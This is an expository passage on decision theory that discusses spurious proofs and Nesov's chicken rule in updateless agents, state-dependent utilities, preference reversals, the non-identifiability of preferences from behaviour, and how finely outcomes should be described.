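The best-known fix is Nesov's rule, which theorists call "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing any payoffs, the agent checks whether its theory proves, for some possible action X, that A is not X. If so, it immediately does X. A theory that proves only truths can't contain such a proof, because the agent would make the conclusion false by doing X.

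*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) gives the agent this rule and an imaginary oracle that can tell whether any given statement is provable. In Newcomb's problem, the theory proves that A = 1 implies U = 1,000,000. If it also proved that A = 1 implies U = 0, it would prove that A is not 1, but the rule makes that unprovable. The agent therefore finds only the genuine payoffs and takes one box. The rule also guarantees the assumption needed to show that F is unique.

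Real programs have no oracle, so Nesov also describes a finite version. Suppose the genuine proofs are at most L long. Combining one of them with a spurious proof no longer than L gives a proof, at most slightly longer than 2L, that the agent doesn't take some action. The agent can therefore search all proofs up to a little beyond that length for predictions of its own action, and do the opposite of any it finds. If its theory is sound, it finds none, so no spurious proof has length L or less. A reader pointed out that the length of this search is part of the agent's code, so changing it could also change L. Nesov agreed that this was possible, and that the programmer would need an upper limit on L that holds despite such changes.

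Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, proved that one class of agents has no alternative to playing chicken. These agents have an oracle, go through the possible utilities of each action in a known order, and record the first one they can prove the action yields. Such an agent takes the $5 bill if it checks 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill, but it takes the $10 bill if it starts with the highest possible utility for both. Starting with the highest utility has the same effect as Nesov's rule, because a proof that the agent won't take an action would also let it prove that the action yields the highest possible utility. For these agents, this is the only search order that guarantees the best result whatever the payoffs are.

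Benson-Tilsen notes that the rule makes the agent deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge, and that the agent might delete the rule if it could rewrite its own code. It is also unclear how to extend the rule to agents that use probabilities. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, add that searching from the best outcome down is reliable only when the agent evaluates itself. Suppose the agent has to find the best output for another program, where "High" is worth 3, "Med" 2 and "Low" 1. If the program always outputs "Low", the theory proves that it never outputs "Med". The theory therefore also proves that if the program outputs "Med", the payoff is 3, so the procedure may recommend "Med".

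Another idea is to tell genuine statements from spurious ones by the length of their proofs, since proving a spurious statement seems to require disproving its premise first. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case where this fails. Action 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that doing so pays 10.

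If the agent took action 1, Peano arithmetic would have proved that action 1 pays 10. It would also prove that the agent takes action 1, and hence that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency. This reasoning can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. But Peano arithmetic is consistent, so it seems that action 1 would have paid 10. The proof doesn't work by disproving its premise, since Peano arithmetic can't prove that the agent won't take action 1.

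*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) presents the difficulty as a dilemma. An agent that acts in accordance with a proof that it will take a certain action is vulnerable to spurious proofs, and an agent willing to defy such a proof is vulnerable to "troll bridge" problems, which resemble the case above.

Learning too much about the predictor causes a similar problem. If a powerful agent simulates a weak predictor and learns what is in the second box, both of its moral arguments include the same amount for that box, and taking both boxes looks better by $1,000. A predictor that foresees this leaves the box empty. Nesov suggested that the agent should also keep itself from predicting the predictor, but left the details open. Dai commented on cousin_it's post thirteen years after its publication that the problem was definitely still unsolved.

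There is still no generally accepted account of what would happen if an agent did something it provably won't do. Demski and Garrabrant list this among the major open problems. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) offers a probabilistic rule, under which an agent considering an action it has no chance of taking infers that it is in a different universe from the actual one. The rule gives definite answers, but they depend on which other universes the agent considers possible. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) specify an exact proof system for programs that prove things about each other, and verify their results with the proof checker Lean. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that Löb's theorem allows two such programs to cooperate when each will do so only if it can prove that the other will.

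### Comparison with per-universe utility

| | Per-universe utility | Ambient decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent starts with | Possible universes, a weight for each, and a function that scores what happens in one universe | A definition of A, a definition of U, and a theory to reason in |
| What the agent infers | How each universe would run, given each output or policy | How U depends on A, expressed as F |
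| What the utility function applies to | The history of one universe | The agent's own action |
| Prior over universes | Needed, in the form of the weights | Not needed, although the definition of U may contain one |

Neither theory explains why an agent should value one thing more than another. Ambient decision theory derives F, but someone had to write the numbers 1,000,000 and 1,000 into the code of world(). The derivation would work the same way whether the definition of U described the agent's attitudes or a utility function that an economist had fitted to its past choices.

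The definition could also contain cousin_it's per-universe utilities. In counterfactual mugging, we can define U as half the agent's balance after heads plus half its balance after tails. The agent then proves that U = 5,050 if it pays and U = 100 if it refuses, as in Dai's calculation. Per-universe utility is therefore a special case of preference in Nesov's sense. Not all such preferences are per-universe utilities, because U could also be the product of the two balances.

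In both theories, the agent has to work out how the world depends on its decision. Nesov claims his theory has the further advantage that nobody has to specify utilities for worlds that don't occur. The agent values only the actual environment, and the values of the alternatives follow from the moral arguments. This saves less work than it might seem to, because the code of world() has to cover both actions even though the agent takes only one. Nesov's theory also needs no special treatment of observations, because the agent takes no input but can choose a whole policy as its action.

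In the comments on cousin_it's post, Nesov and cousin_it disagreed about the role of priors in UDT. Nesov treated the universal prior as part of UDT and said that ambient decision theory drops the assumptions about probability, whereas cousin_it thought that UDT could use any prior. Nesov also said that the usual small problems contain no priors, "just one utility definition of interest", while cousin_it said that they use small, specialised ones. In counterfactual mugging, they would only be disagreeing about whether to call the two weights of 1/2 a prior or part of the utility definition. Nesov's more substantial objection was to the universal prior, which he considered wrong for most preferences, including human ones.

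Dropping the weights doesn't remove the need for probabilities about mathematics. In cousin_it's example with the extra $1, the agent can prove that the first action yields 5 or 6 and the second yields 10 or 11. Nesov proposed letting the agent act on such ranges, which here clearly favor the second action. But another commenter changed the payoffs so that the ranges overlap. The first action now pays $5, plus $6 if anyone ever proves that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check have no fast method of solution. The second pays $10, plus $5 if anyone ever proves that P = NP. The first action yields 5 or 11, and the second yields 10 or 15. If the agent is sure that nobody will prove P = NP, the first action has the higher expected utility when the chance of a proof that P ≠ NP is above 5/6. Dai's agent would get this probability from its mathematical intuition,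 but an agent that relies only on proofs cannot estimate it.

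## Whether choices single out one utility function

Savage proved that preferences satisfying his postulates fit exactly one probability function and, apart from the choice of zero and unit, one utility function. His proof covers only utility functions that give an outcome the same number in every state. If an outcome can matter more in some states than in others, many combinations of beliefs and utilities fit the same choices, so even a large number of choices may not reveal what an agent wants.

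### Utilities that vary with the state

Suppose Ann thinks rain and dry weather are equally probable. Dry weather makes her thirsty, so what she drinks matters twice as much to her when it's dry. Her utilities for tea, coffee and juice are 1, 0.75 and 0 in the rain, and 2, 1.5 and 0 in dry weather. Her friend Dora's utilities are 1, 0.75 and 0 in any weather, but Dora thinks the probability of rain is 1/3.

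| Act | Ann's expected utility | Dora's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Tea if it rains, juice if it's dry | 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.5 | 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0 = 0.33 |
| Juice if it rains, tea if it's dry | 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 2 = 1 | 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1 = 0.67 |
| Coffee in any weather | 1/2 × 0.75 + 1/2 × 1.5 = 1.125 | 1/3 × 0.75 + 2/3 × 0.75 = 0.75 |

Each of Ann's totals is 1.5 times Dora's. The same is true of every other act involving these drinks, so the two women would choose alike from any menu. In general, if utility depends on the state, the expected utility of an act is

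EU(A) = Σ P(s) × u_s(A(s)),

where u_s is the utility function for state s. We can multiply P(s) by any positive number and divide u_s by the same number without changing the result. The new probabilities may not add up to one, but rescaling them changes every act's total by the same factor. Choices therefore fix only the product of probability and utility in each state.

*Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* illustrates the point with April and Autumn, who are deciding whether to fund research on AI alignment. April thinks the research is 10% likely to work and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. Autumn thinks it is 0.001% likely to work and that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion. Both get an expected value of 1 billion lives, so they make the same funding decisions. But a side bet could tell them apart, whereas no bet on the weather with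 drinks as prizes can tell Ann from Dora. April would pay $1 for a ticket that pays $100 if the research works, and Autumn wouldn't, provided that money matters as much to each of them whether or not it works.

Savage's postulates allow Ann's preferences. One of them, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls state neutrality, requires only that she rank outcomes in the same order in every state, and she does. It would exclude someone who prefers soup to lemonade in the rain and lemonade to soup in the sun. Another postulate requires that which event she would rather bet on not depend on the prize, and it doesn't, because thirst doubles the importance of every drink. An observer using Savage's method would therefore conclude that Ann thinks the probability of rain is 1/3, which is what Dora thinks.

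The ticket method that measured the umbrella walker's beliefs leads to the same mistake. If the prize is tea instead of juice, a bet on rain is worth 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 to Ann. A ticket can win in either weather, so a one-third chance of winning is worth 1/3 × (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2), which is also 0.5. She is therefore indifferent between the bet and a ticket when a third of the tickets win.

Ann's case at least has a natural description, in which thirst explains the doubling. In *State-Dependent Utilities*, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane (1990) gave an example with two currencies where it is harder to say which description is right. A dollar will turn out to be worth 100, 125 or 150 yen. Someone is indifferent between three bets, each of which pays a dollar in a different one of these cases. If a dollar is equally valuable to them in all three cases, the cases must be equally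 probable. But if a yen is equally valuable in all three, a dollar is worth most in the third case, and the probabilities must be about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27.

David Matolcsi raises the same difficulty for bets on hyperinflation in *Probabilities are not the right concept*. Suppose someone thinks hyperinflation has a 20% chance and would reduce the value of a dollar to a tenth. A dollar payable only after hyperinflation is worth 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to this person, and a dollar payable only without it is worth 0.8. An observer who ignored the change in value would infer a probability of 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4%. Matolcsi looks for a prize whose value doesn't depend on the outcome being bet on, and suggests a happy planet appearing far away. This works for hyperinflation, but not for a question such as how many alien civilisations exist, because another planet might add less to a universe already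 full of life.

In 1983 Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind suggested asking what a person would prefer if the states had stipulated probabilities. If both women suppose that rain has a probability of 1/2, Ann would still rather win tea in dry weather, while Dora would be indifferent. An observer can infer Ann's thirst from these answers only because he has fixed the beliefs in advance, so someone who wants to define belief by choice can't easily use them.

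### Probabilities of universes or degrees of caring

The same ambiguity affects Dai's updateless agents, with universes in place of states. Suppose an agent gives universe P1 a weight of 1/3 and P2 a weight of 2/3, and applies the same utility function to both. It will return the same outputs as an agent that considers the two equally probable but cares twice as much about what happens in P2. Its outputs will also match those of an agent that gives P2 a probability of 0.2 but cares eight times as much about it, since 0.2 × 8 is twice 0.8.

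A commenter called AlephNeil asked cousin_it whether the weights were meant to be probabilities or measures of how much an agent cares about each world. If they are probabilities, UDT is just the rule of choosing the strategy with the highest expected utility before any observation. If they measure caring, two agents can have different weights without either being wrong, and AlephNeil thought this contradicted the idea that everyone should use the universal prior.

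cousin_it replied by asking what they would be probabilities of. A sorting program that receives the list (1, 3, 2) runs in every universe where something calls it with that list. From the program's point of view, he argued, there is no fact about which of those universes it is in. He also saw no need for everyone to use the universal prior, which depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language.

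His argument counts against reading a weight as the probability that the agent is in a particular universe, but not against reading it as the probability that the universe is real. If only one of P1 and P2 exists, there is a fact about which one it is, even if the agent would run identically in either.

Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* lists both readings, along with two others, and finds something arbitrary in all four:

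- Only one possible world is real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one. But we know nothing about what would make one world real rather than another.
- All possible worlds are real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one I am in. Before I observe anything, I seem to have no reason to favour any world, yet the weights can't all be equal.
- Some worlds are more real than others, and probabilities measure how real each one is. Again, we have no information about what determines this.
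- All possible worlds are real, and probabilities measure how much I care about each. This is also arbitrary, but perhaps people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

Dai leaned towards the last reading because it is the most compatible with arbitrariness. A later LessWrong post, *What does "probability" really mean?* (2022), reported that many people also seemed to prefer this reading, although its author had reservations.

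A reader of Dai's post objected that this reading seems to allow wishful thinking, because if no fact determines which world is real, people could give all the weight to worlds where everything turns out well. One reply was that people already care about other worlds too, and changing their weights would not improve matters any more than assigning infinite utility to everything would. Another was that if someone proved to you that all possible worlds are real, you probably wouldn't start putting all your money into lottery tickets, which suggests that you already care more about worlds with simple laws. The objector answered that wishing had never worked in the past, and took this as evidence of living in one particular, simple world.

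But such evidence can't show which reading is correct, because choices change in the same way under both. Suppose Ann and Dora hear a forecast that is nine times as likely before rain as before dry weather. Ann's odds of rain go from 1:1 to 9:1, and Dora's from 1:2 to 9:2. Since Ann still cares twice as much about dry weather, she weighs rain against dry weather 9:2, as does Dora, who cares equally about both.

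The women would start to choose differently from each other if someone replaced their beliefs instead of giving them evidence. With new odds of 9:1, Ann would weigh the states 9:2 and Dora 9:1. Dai's *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009) describes a similar replacement in Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition. An AI would work out what an idealised humanity would want, in part by replacing people's wrong beliefs with right ones, while treating their values with much more respect. The AI would have to know which part of Ann's 1:2 weighting was belief and which was value, and it couldn't learn that from her choices.

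One commenter on Dai's post suggested a reason to divide preferences into priors and utilities in one way rather than another. If people start with similar priors and differ mainly in their utilities, they can tell each other their conclusions without passing on all their evidence. The division would then be a fact about how people communicate, and an observer might be able to discover it without offering them bets.

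### Acts that nobody could perform

Even if utility doesn't vary with the state, Savage's proof requires preferences between some strange acts. He compares two outcomes by comparing two constant acts, each of which yields one of the outcomes in every state, so his proof assumes that every outcome has a constant act. In his omelette problem, one of these acts would yield a six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg was rotten.

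Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, give the example of a traveller who can go to a nearby city by plane or by train. One outcome of choosing the plane is arriving by plane at a certain time. This can't happen if the airline cancels the flight, but the constant act with that outcome would make it happen anyway. Their earlier paper, *Context-dependent Utilities*, calls this ability to move outcomes between states "miraculous" in many cases. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* objects more generally that Savage's agent must rank acts it considers impossible, such as controlling whether there is a nuclear attack by flipping a coin.

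This is a difficulty for the view that utility summarises choice, since nobody will ever choose from options that include a miracle, such as arriving on a cancelled plane. A defender of the view can appeal to hypothetical choices, but it is unclear what a traveller would choose if offered that arrival, or whether there is any fact about what they would choose.

Gaifman and Liu prove that two constant acts are enough, as long as the agent isn't indifferent between them. As a rough illustration, suppose the traveller can get either £100 or nothing, whatever happens to the flight. Bets with these prizes reveal the traveller's probabilities. The observer can then consider only the states in which the plane flies, and ask what chance of £100 in those states the traveller would find as good as arriving by plane, so nobody has to imagine that a cancelled flight arrives.

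The method assigns utilities only to outcomes that some act has a nonzero probability of producing, and it ranks only acts with finitely many outcomes. Gaifman and Liu think this is enough because the theory should be about choices between finitely many options. But each of the two constant acts must still have the same utility in every state. If £100 is more useful to the traveller when the flight is cancelled, the observer will overestimate the probability of a cancellation. The theorem makes Savage's assumptions more realistic but doesn't remove the ambiguity between Ann and Dora.

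The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory does without constant acts altogether. His agent ranks propositions by how welcome each would be as news. The value of a proposition is the average utility of the worlds in which it is true, weighted by their probabilities. But in this theory preferences determine even less. Dai's post on beliefs and values reports an observation by Nesov that two probability functions can represent such preferences, and that we can mix the two until it isn't clear which one stands for belief. Here is an example with three possible worlds:

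| World | First probability | First utility | Second probability | Second utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/12 | 1 | 3/12 | 10 |
| 2 | 4/12 | 2 | 4/12 | 15 |
| 3 | 4/12 | 3 | 5/12 | 18 |

With the first pair of functions, the news that either world 1 or world 3 is actual has a value of (1 + 3)/2 = 2, the same as the news that world 2 is actual. With the second pair, it has a value of (3 × 10 + 5 × 18)/8 = 15, again the same as for world 2. The two pairs also rank every other piece of news in the same order. An observer therefore can't tell whether the agent thinks the three worlds equally probable and evenly spaced in value, or thinks the better worlds more probable but sees less of a difference between the second and third than between the first and second.

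We construct the second column of probabilities by multiplying each probability in the first column by its utility, rescaling the products to add up to one, and averaging each result with the original probability. In Jeffrey's theory, this kind of ambiguity disappears only if the agent's utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In all these cases, too many utility functions fit an agent's choices, but psychologists have also found people whose choices don't fit any. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) report three experiments in which 261 male undergraduates chose between two bets at a time and later priced each bet separately. In each pair, the "P bet" had a higher probability of winning and the "$ bet" had a larger prize. Some students named selling prices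 and others buying prices, and they either played the bets for real or received an hourly wage.

Students who chose the P bet often put a higher price on the $ bet. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students did this for every pair in which they had chosen the P bet.

Suppose the P bet is a 90% chance of £4 and the $ bet is a 30% chance of £12, so both pay £3.60 on average. Someone chooses the P bet, but values it at £3.50 and the $ bet at £5. If these prices are accurate, this person is indifferent between the $ bet and £5, prefers £5 to £3.50, and is indifferent between £3.50 and the P bet. By transitivity, they should prefer the $ bet, which they turned down. A trader could sell them the $ bet for £5, swap it for the P bet, and buy that back for £3.50, leaving them with no bet and £1.50 poorer.

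Lichtenstein and Slovic explained the reversals by how people price a bet. People start with the amount they could win and adjust it downwards to allow for the chance of losing. If they don't adjust far enough, they set too high a price on a bet with a large prize. Choosing between two bets has no such natural starting point. Lichtenstein and Slovic didn't think this behaviour was necessarily irrational, but they thought it cast doubt on expected utility as a description of how people decide.

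The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment in 1979, hoping to show that the effect didn't apply to economics. One possible reason was that the students in the earlier experiments might not have had enough incentive to think carefully. But when people chose the P bet, they priced the $ bet higher 56% of the time if they were paid a flat fee, and 70% of the time if real money depended on their answers. The opposite reversal, choosing the $ bet and pricing the P bet higher, was much rarer, so random mistakes don't explain the pattern well.

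Later research has mostly tried to explain the effect. In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna concluded that intransitive choices were not the main cause, and that choosing and pricing seem to involve different mental processes. An eye-tracking study, *Attentional shifts and preference reversals*, found evidence that attention plays a part.

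Karni and Zvi Safra had pointed out in 1987 that the pricing procedure relies on expected utility. In the usual procedure, the experimenter draws a random offer and buys the bet if the offer is at least as high as the stated price. Stating one's true value is guaranteed to be the best strategy only for someone who satisfies independence. People who violate independence might therefore have transitive preferences and still state prices that conflict with their choices. Either way, their behaviour as a whole does not maximise the expectation of any single utility function.

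### Separating values from mistakes

If utilities are attitudes, the person in the example may really prefer the P bet and price the bets wrongly, or really prefer the $ bet and choose wrongly. To tell which, an observer needs to know how the person's wants lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't learn this from behaviour alone.

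A reward function, R, describes a person's wants by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner, p, turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's skills, biases and errors. The observer already knows the person's whole policy, so watching the person for longer can't help. The task is to find the planner and the reward function that together produce it.

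Their first theorem states that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the policy. If Ann always orders tea, she may want tea, or she may want juice and choose badly.

This ambiguity is more serious than the arbitrary zero and unit of a utility scale. It also differs from the ambiguity left when an observer has seen a rational agent in too few environments, which more observation can remove. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how much harm this ambiguity could do when someone tries to act on Ann's behalf. Whatever this helper does, there is a reward function for which the loss is at least half the largest possible.

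Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. They then construct three absurd explanations of any policy. Applied to Ann, these are:

- Ann wants nothing, and her planner always returns her actual policy.
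- Ann gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Ann gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation of Ann's behaviour can be. Given a correct explanation, we can calculate her policy by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines of code then turn the policy into any of the three. So none of them can be much longer than the shortest correct explanation.

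Every explanation of a person's choices also has a nearly as simple alternative, in which the person wants the opposite and pursues it in the opposite way. The man who hates getting wet but always chooses to get soaked makes the same choices as a man who loves getting wet and is very good at getting soaked. An observer who prefers simpler explanations has no reason to choose between them.

These results depend on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the correct explanation is one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which reversing a sign or picking the largest number in a list takes only a short program, which seems a fair assumption.

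They also conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. A reasonable explanation would have to specify, for instance, how much irrelevant numbers affect what Ann will pay, and why this bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, even within one culture, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument.

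The conjecture may be wrong. If Ann's brain contains goals and a process for pursuing them, the shortest description of her behaviour might include both. The reasonable explanation would then be about as simple as the absurd ones, but an observer who relied on simplicity still could not choose between them.

People often agree about what others want and when others have made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simple explanations, that they didn't learn from observation. The two researchers call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them would let an observer infer the rest from behaviour.

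A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose the better option and make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In the standard version, the odds of choosing one option over another are e to the power of the difference in their utilities. Suppose Ann chooses tea over coffee about 73% of the time, and coffee over juice about 95% of the time. The odds are roughly 2.7:1 and 20:1, so the utility differences are their natural logarithms, about 1 and 3. Coffee is therefore three quarters of the way from juice to tea, which is what the observer found earlier by offering her lotteries.

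The result depends on the assumption that Ann usually chooses the better option. An observer who thought she usually chose the worse one would infer the same scale in reverse. The assumption fails if people repeatedly make the same mistake, for example by choosing coffee out of habit.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2023) took the planner as given and worked out which reward functions remain possible. In tasks with several steps, noisily rational behaviour still leaves some ambiguity about when the agent receives its rewards. For example, if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, an observer can't detect a bonus for entering a room that is always cancelled by an equal penalty for leaving. They also examined when this ambiguity matters. For instance, an observer who only wants to know the best policy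 in the same environment may not need to resolve it.

### Meaningless differences or further evidence

Someone who thinks that utility summarises choice can say that Ann and Dora do not really differ. They would choose alike from every menu, so asking which of them cares more about dry weather is like asking whether temperature really starts at zero Celsius. On this view, giving each outcome the same utility in every state is just a convenient way to record their choices, and the man who always gets soaked and his mirror image, who loves getting wet, are the same man described in two ways.

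On this reply, Savage's probabilities would no longer measure belief in the ordinary sense, because Ann says that rain and dry weather are equally likely but the convention gives her a probability of 1/3 for rain. Anyone who wanted to correct her beliefs would first have to decide what they were. The reply also doesn't help with preference reversals, where no single utility function fits both people's choices between bets and the prices they put on them. One could fit a separate function to each task, but neither function would predict what the same people do in the other task.

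Someone who thinks utilities are attitudes can look for evidence other than choices between options. We could ask Ann how likely she thinks rain is, or see how surprised she looks when it rains. Measurements of attention might help show how the large prize influences the price of a $ bet. Dietrich and List would regard this as ordinary scientific practice.

But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to speech and facial expressions as much as to purchases, since these are also actions. An observer who relies on Ann's answers has to assume that she is usually sincere and knows fairly well what she feels and wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change what people say they value. Still, it seems much more reasonable to assume that Ann is mostly right about whether she is thirsty than that she wants the opposite of everything she pursues.

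The observer can read the code of Dai's agent. It might contain weights of 1/2 and 1/2 and a utility function that counts P2 double, or weights of 1/3 and 2/3 and the same utility function for both universes. But the code doesn't settle whether the weights are probabilities, since a programmer could give them any label. If a weather program used the same 1/2 to choose drinks and to issue forecasts, we would have good reason to call it a probability of rain. A second use for the weight of a whole universe is harder to find. An agent that stored only the products of its weights and utilities would also make the same decisions.

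## What utility should be a function of

Every method for finding Ann's utilities has assumed that they should be assigned to drinks. If she also cares about something else, such as whether she is taking the last cup of tea, her choices between drinks may look inconsistent even though they are sensible. An observer can deal with this by describing the outcomes in more detail. But with enough detail, any behaviour maximises some utility function, so theorists have to decide how much detail to allow.

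### A treat for one child

Wolfgang Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* discusses an example by the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather give the treat to Ben than to Abbie, but she would most like to toss a fair coin for it. To keep the decision table simple, we can assume that she tosses the coin whatever she decides.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
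|---|---|---|
| Give it to Abbie | Abbie gets the treat | Abbie gets the treat |
| Give it to Ben | Ben gets the treat | Ben gets the treat |
| Let the coin decide | Abbie gets the treat | Ben gets the treat |

The expected utility of letting the coin decide is halfway between those of the other two options, so it can't be higher than both. No utility function over these outcomes fits the mother's preferences, even though wanting to be fair isn't irrational.

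The table leaves out how the child gets the treat. Suppose the mother's utility is 1 if she gives it to Abbie, 2 if she gives it to Ben, 3 if Abbie wins it in a fair toss and 4 if Ben does. The three options then have expected utilities of 1, 2 and 3.5, which matches her ranking.

The same method works for the Allais choices. One suggestion was that the table omits the frustration of ending up with nothing after turning down a certain £1,000. Schwarz points out that people may dislike risk even when nobody will be frustrated. For example, someone close to death might choose for their children, who will receive the money without hearing about the draw. If this person still prefers the certain £1,000, we can describe the bad outcome as "£0, after taking an avoidable risk".

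Economists usually exclude such descriptions and assign utility only to material goods. This lets them derive results such as the law of demand and make definite predictions, including the false one that nobody would toss a coin to decide who gets a treat. Schwarz wants a general theory of belief, desire and choice, so he places no limits on what people can care about. A common objection is that his version predicts nothing, since we can always suppose that people want to do exactly what they do. He replies that many respectable scientific theories make predictions only when combined with other assumptions, and that we often have good evidence about what people want. For instance, we can safely assume that players in the world chess championship want to win and know where the pieces are.

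This is a reasonable defence if utilities are attitudes, because evidence about attitudes can come from outside the choice we are trying to explain. It is less helpful to someone who wants to construct utilities from choices, because detailed outcomes interfere with the construction. To measure the mother's utilities by the standard gamble, an observer would have to offer her a lottery between "I simply give it to Abbie" and "I simply give it to Ben". But if a lottery determines who gets the treat, she hasn't simply given it to anyone. The lottery is logically impossible, so we can hardly expect her to have a view about how it compares with other options.

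Savage's theory has a similar difficulty. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone is deciding whether to buy cocoa or lemonade for the weekend, and lemonade is better in hot weather. Savage requires the ranking of outcomes to be the same in every state, so the outcome must be "lemonade in hot weather" rather than just "lemonade". But he also requires the agent to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including one that yields "lemonade in hot weather" when it is cold. Adding detail to outcomes makes the first requirement more plausible and the second less so, and it makes Savage's constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state, even stranger.

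### A utility function for any behaviour

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, takes detailed outcomes to their limit. Suppose we know an agent's whole policy, and let an outcome be a complete history of everything that happens, including what the agent does. We can then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

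Over ten steps the agent scores 10, and one that departs from the policy at any step scores at most 9. So every agent maximises some utility function, including a robot that only twitches and a program that always picks the action whose name comes first alphabetically.

If outcomes are histories, Cleo, whose preferences between drinks are circular, is no longer inconsistent either. She may like best the history in which she pays three pence to end up with the juice she started with, in which case the money pump has not made her worse off by her own preferences.

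Armstrong and Mindermann used much the same utility function as one of their three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour. Shah argues against the claim that a very intelligent AI system would have to pursue goals because it would otherwise be inconsistent. He answers that consistency guarantees only that some utility function fits the system's behaviour, and one also fits the behaviour of the twitching robot, which has no goals. He does expect a system that contains an explicit utility function and maximises it to usually pursue goals, because a function that someone can write down is probably fairly simple.

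The construction is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof that only preferences satisfying their axioms fit a utility function, because most of those axioms are about lotteries. If we just see an agent choose one history over others in a world without chance, the axioms require only a transitive ranking, and we can always provide one by putting the chosen history at the top. Shah later agreed that expected utility is not an empty description if we also know what the agent would do in counterfactual situations. This is a significant concession, although some of the lotteries we would need are impossible for the same reason as the mother's.

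Another way to give the theory more content is to assign utility to snapshots of the world at a single time. The robot's twitching would then matter only if it changed something else. But Shah points out that snapshots leave out things we care about. A snapshot of Ben eating the treat, for example, doesn't show whether the mother was fair. A reader of Shah's post objected that training an agent on its results would in any case eliminate a taste for going round in circles. That may well be true, but the representation theorems don't cover how agents acquire their preferences.

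### Agents that value the right act

McAllister proposed an interpretation of updateless agents that resembles Shah's construction. One explanation of why the agent pays in counterfactual mugging is that it still cares about what happens after tails. McAllister suggested that we could instead imagine an agent that believes in only one actual world and cares only about that world. It wants only to do the right act there, where the right act is the one that maximises the fixed function its programmer gave it.

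On this interpretation, the agent loses money by paying but gives up nothing it values. The weights in its function are just part of the definition of the right act, not probabilities or degrees of caring. Omega could persuade such an agent to give up dollars but never utility, because whatever the agent does, it gets the satisfaction of having done the right thing.

Dai replied that any possible agent could be interpreted this way, so he didn't see how the interpretation helped to understand UDT. He seems to be right, since an agent that refuses to pay also maximises some function, and we could equally say that it values refusing as the right act. McAllister had presented the idea as a way to imagine the agent's thinking rather than as a claim about how UDT works. After criticism from Nesov, he restricted it to agents with per-universe utilities.

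Another reader imagined an agent that always takes the first option it hears but reacts to the results as a human would. In Newcomb's problem, it takes one box or two depending on which option it hears first, and it is delighted if it gets the million. If utilities are attitudes, this agent values money and chooses badly. Under McAllister's interpretation, it instead desires to take the first option, though it shows no other sign of that desire.

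### Rules for telling outcomes apart

The philosopher John Broome proposed limiting redescription by asking which differences between outcomes are worth caring about. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) reconstructs his argument, which uses the example of Maurice. Maurice chooses to stay at home rather than visit Rome, but he would choose Rome over a mountaineering trip, and mountaineering over staying at home.

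These preferences form a cycle, like Cleo's. Maurice explains that it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering, but not when he could have gone to Rome. If we count these as two different outcomes, he can rank his options consistently:

1. Staying at home after turning down Rome.
2. Visiting Rome.
3. Mountaineering.
4. Staying at home after turning down mountaineering.

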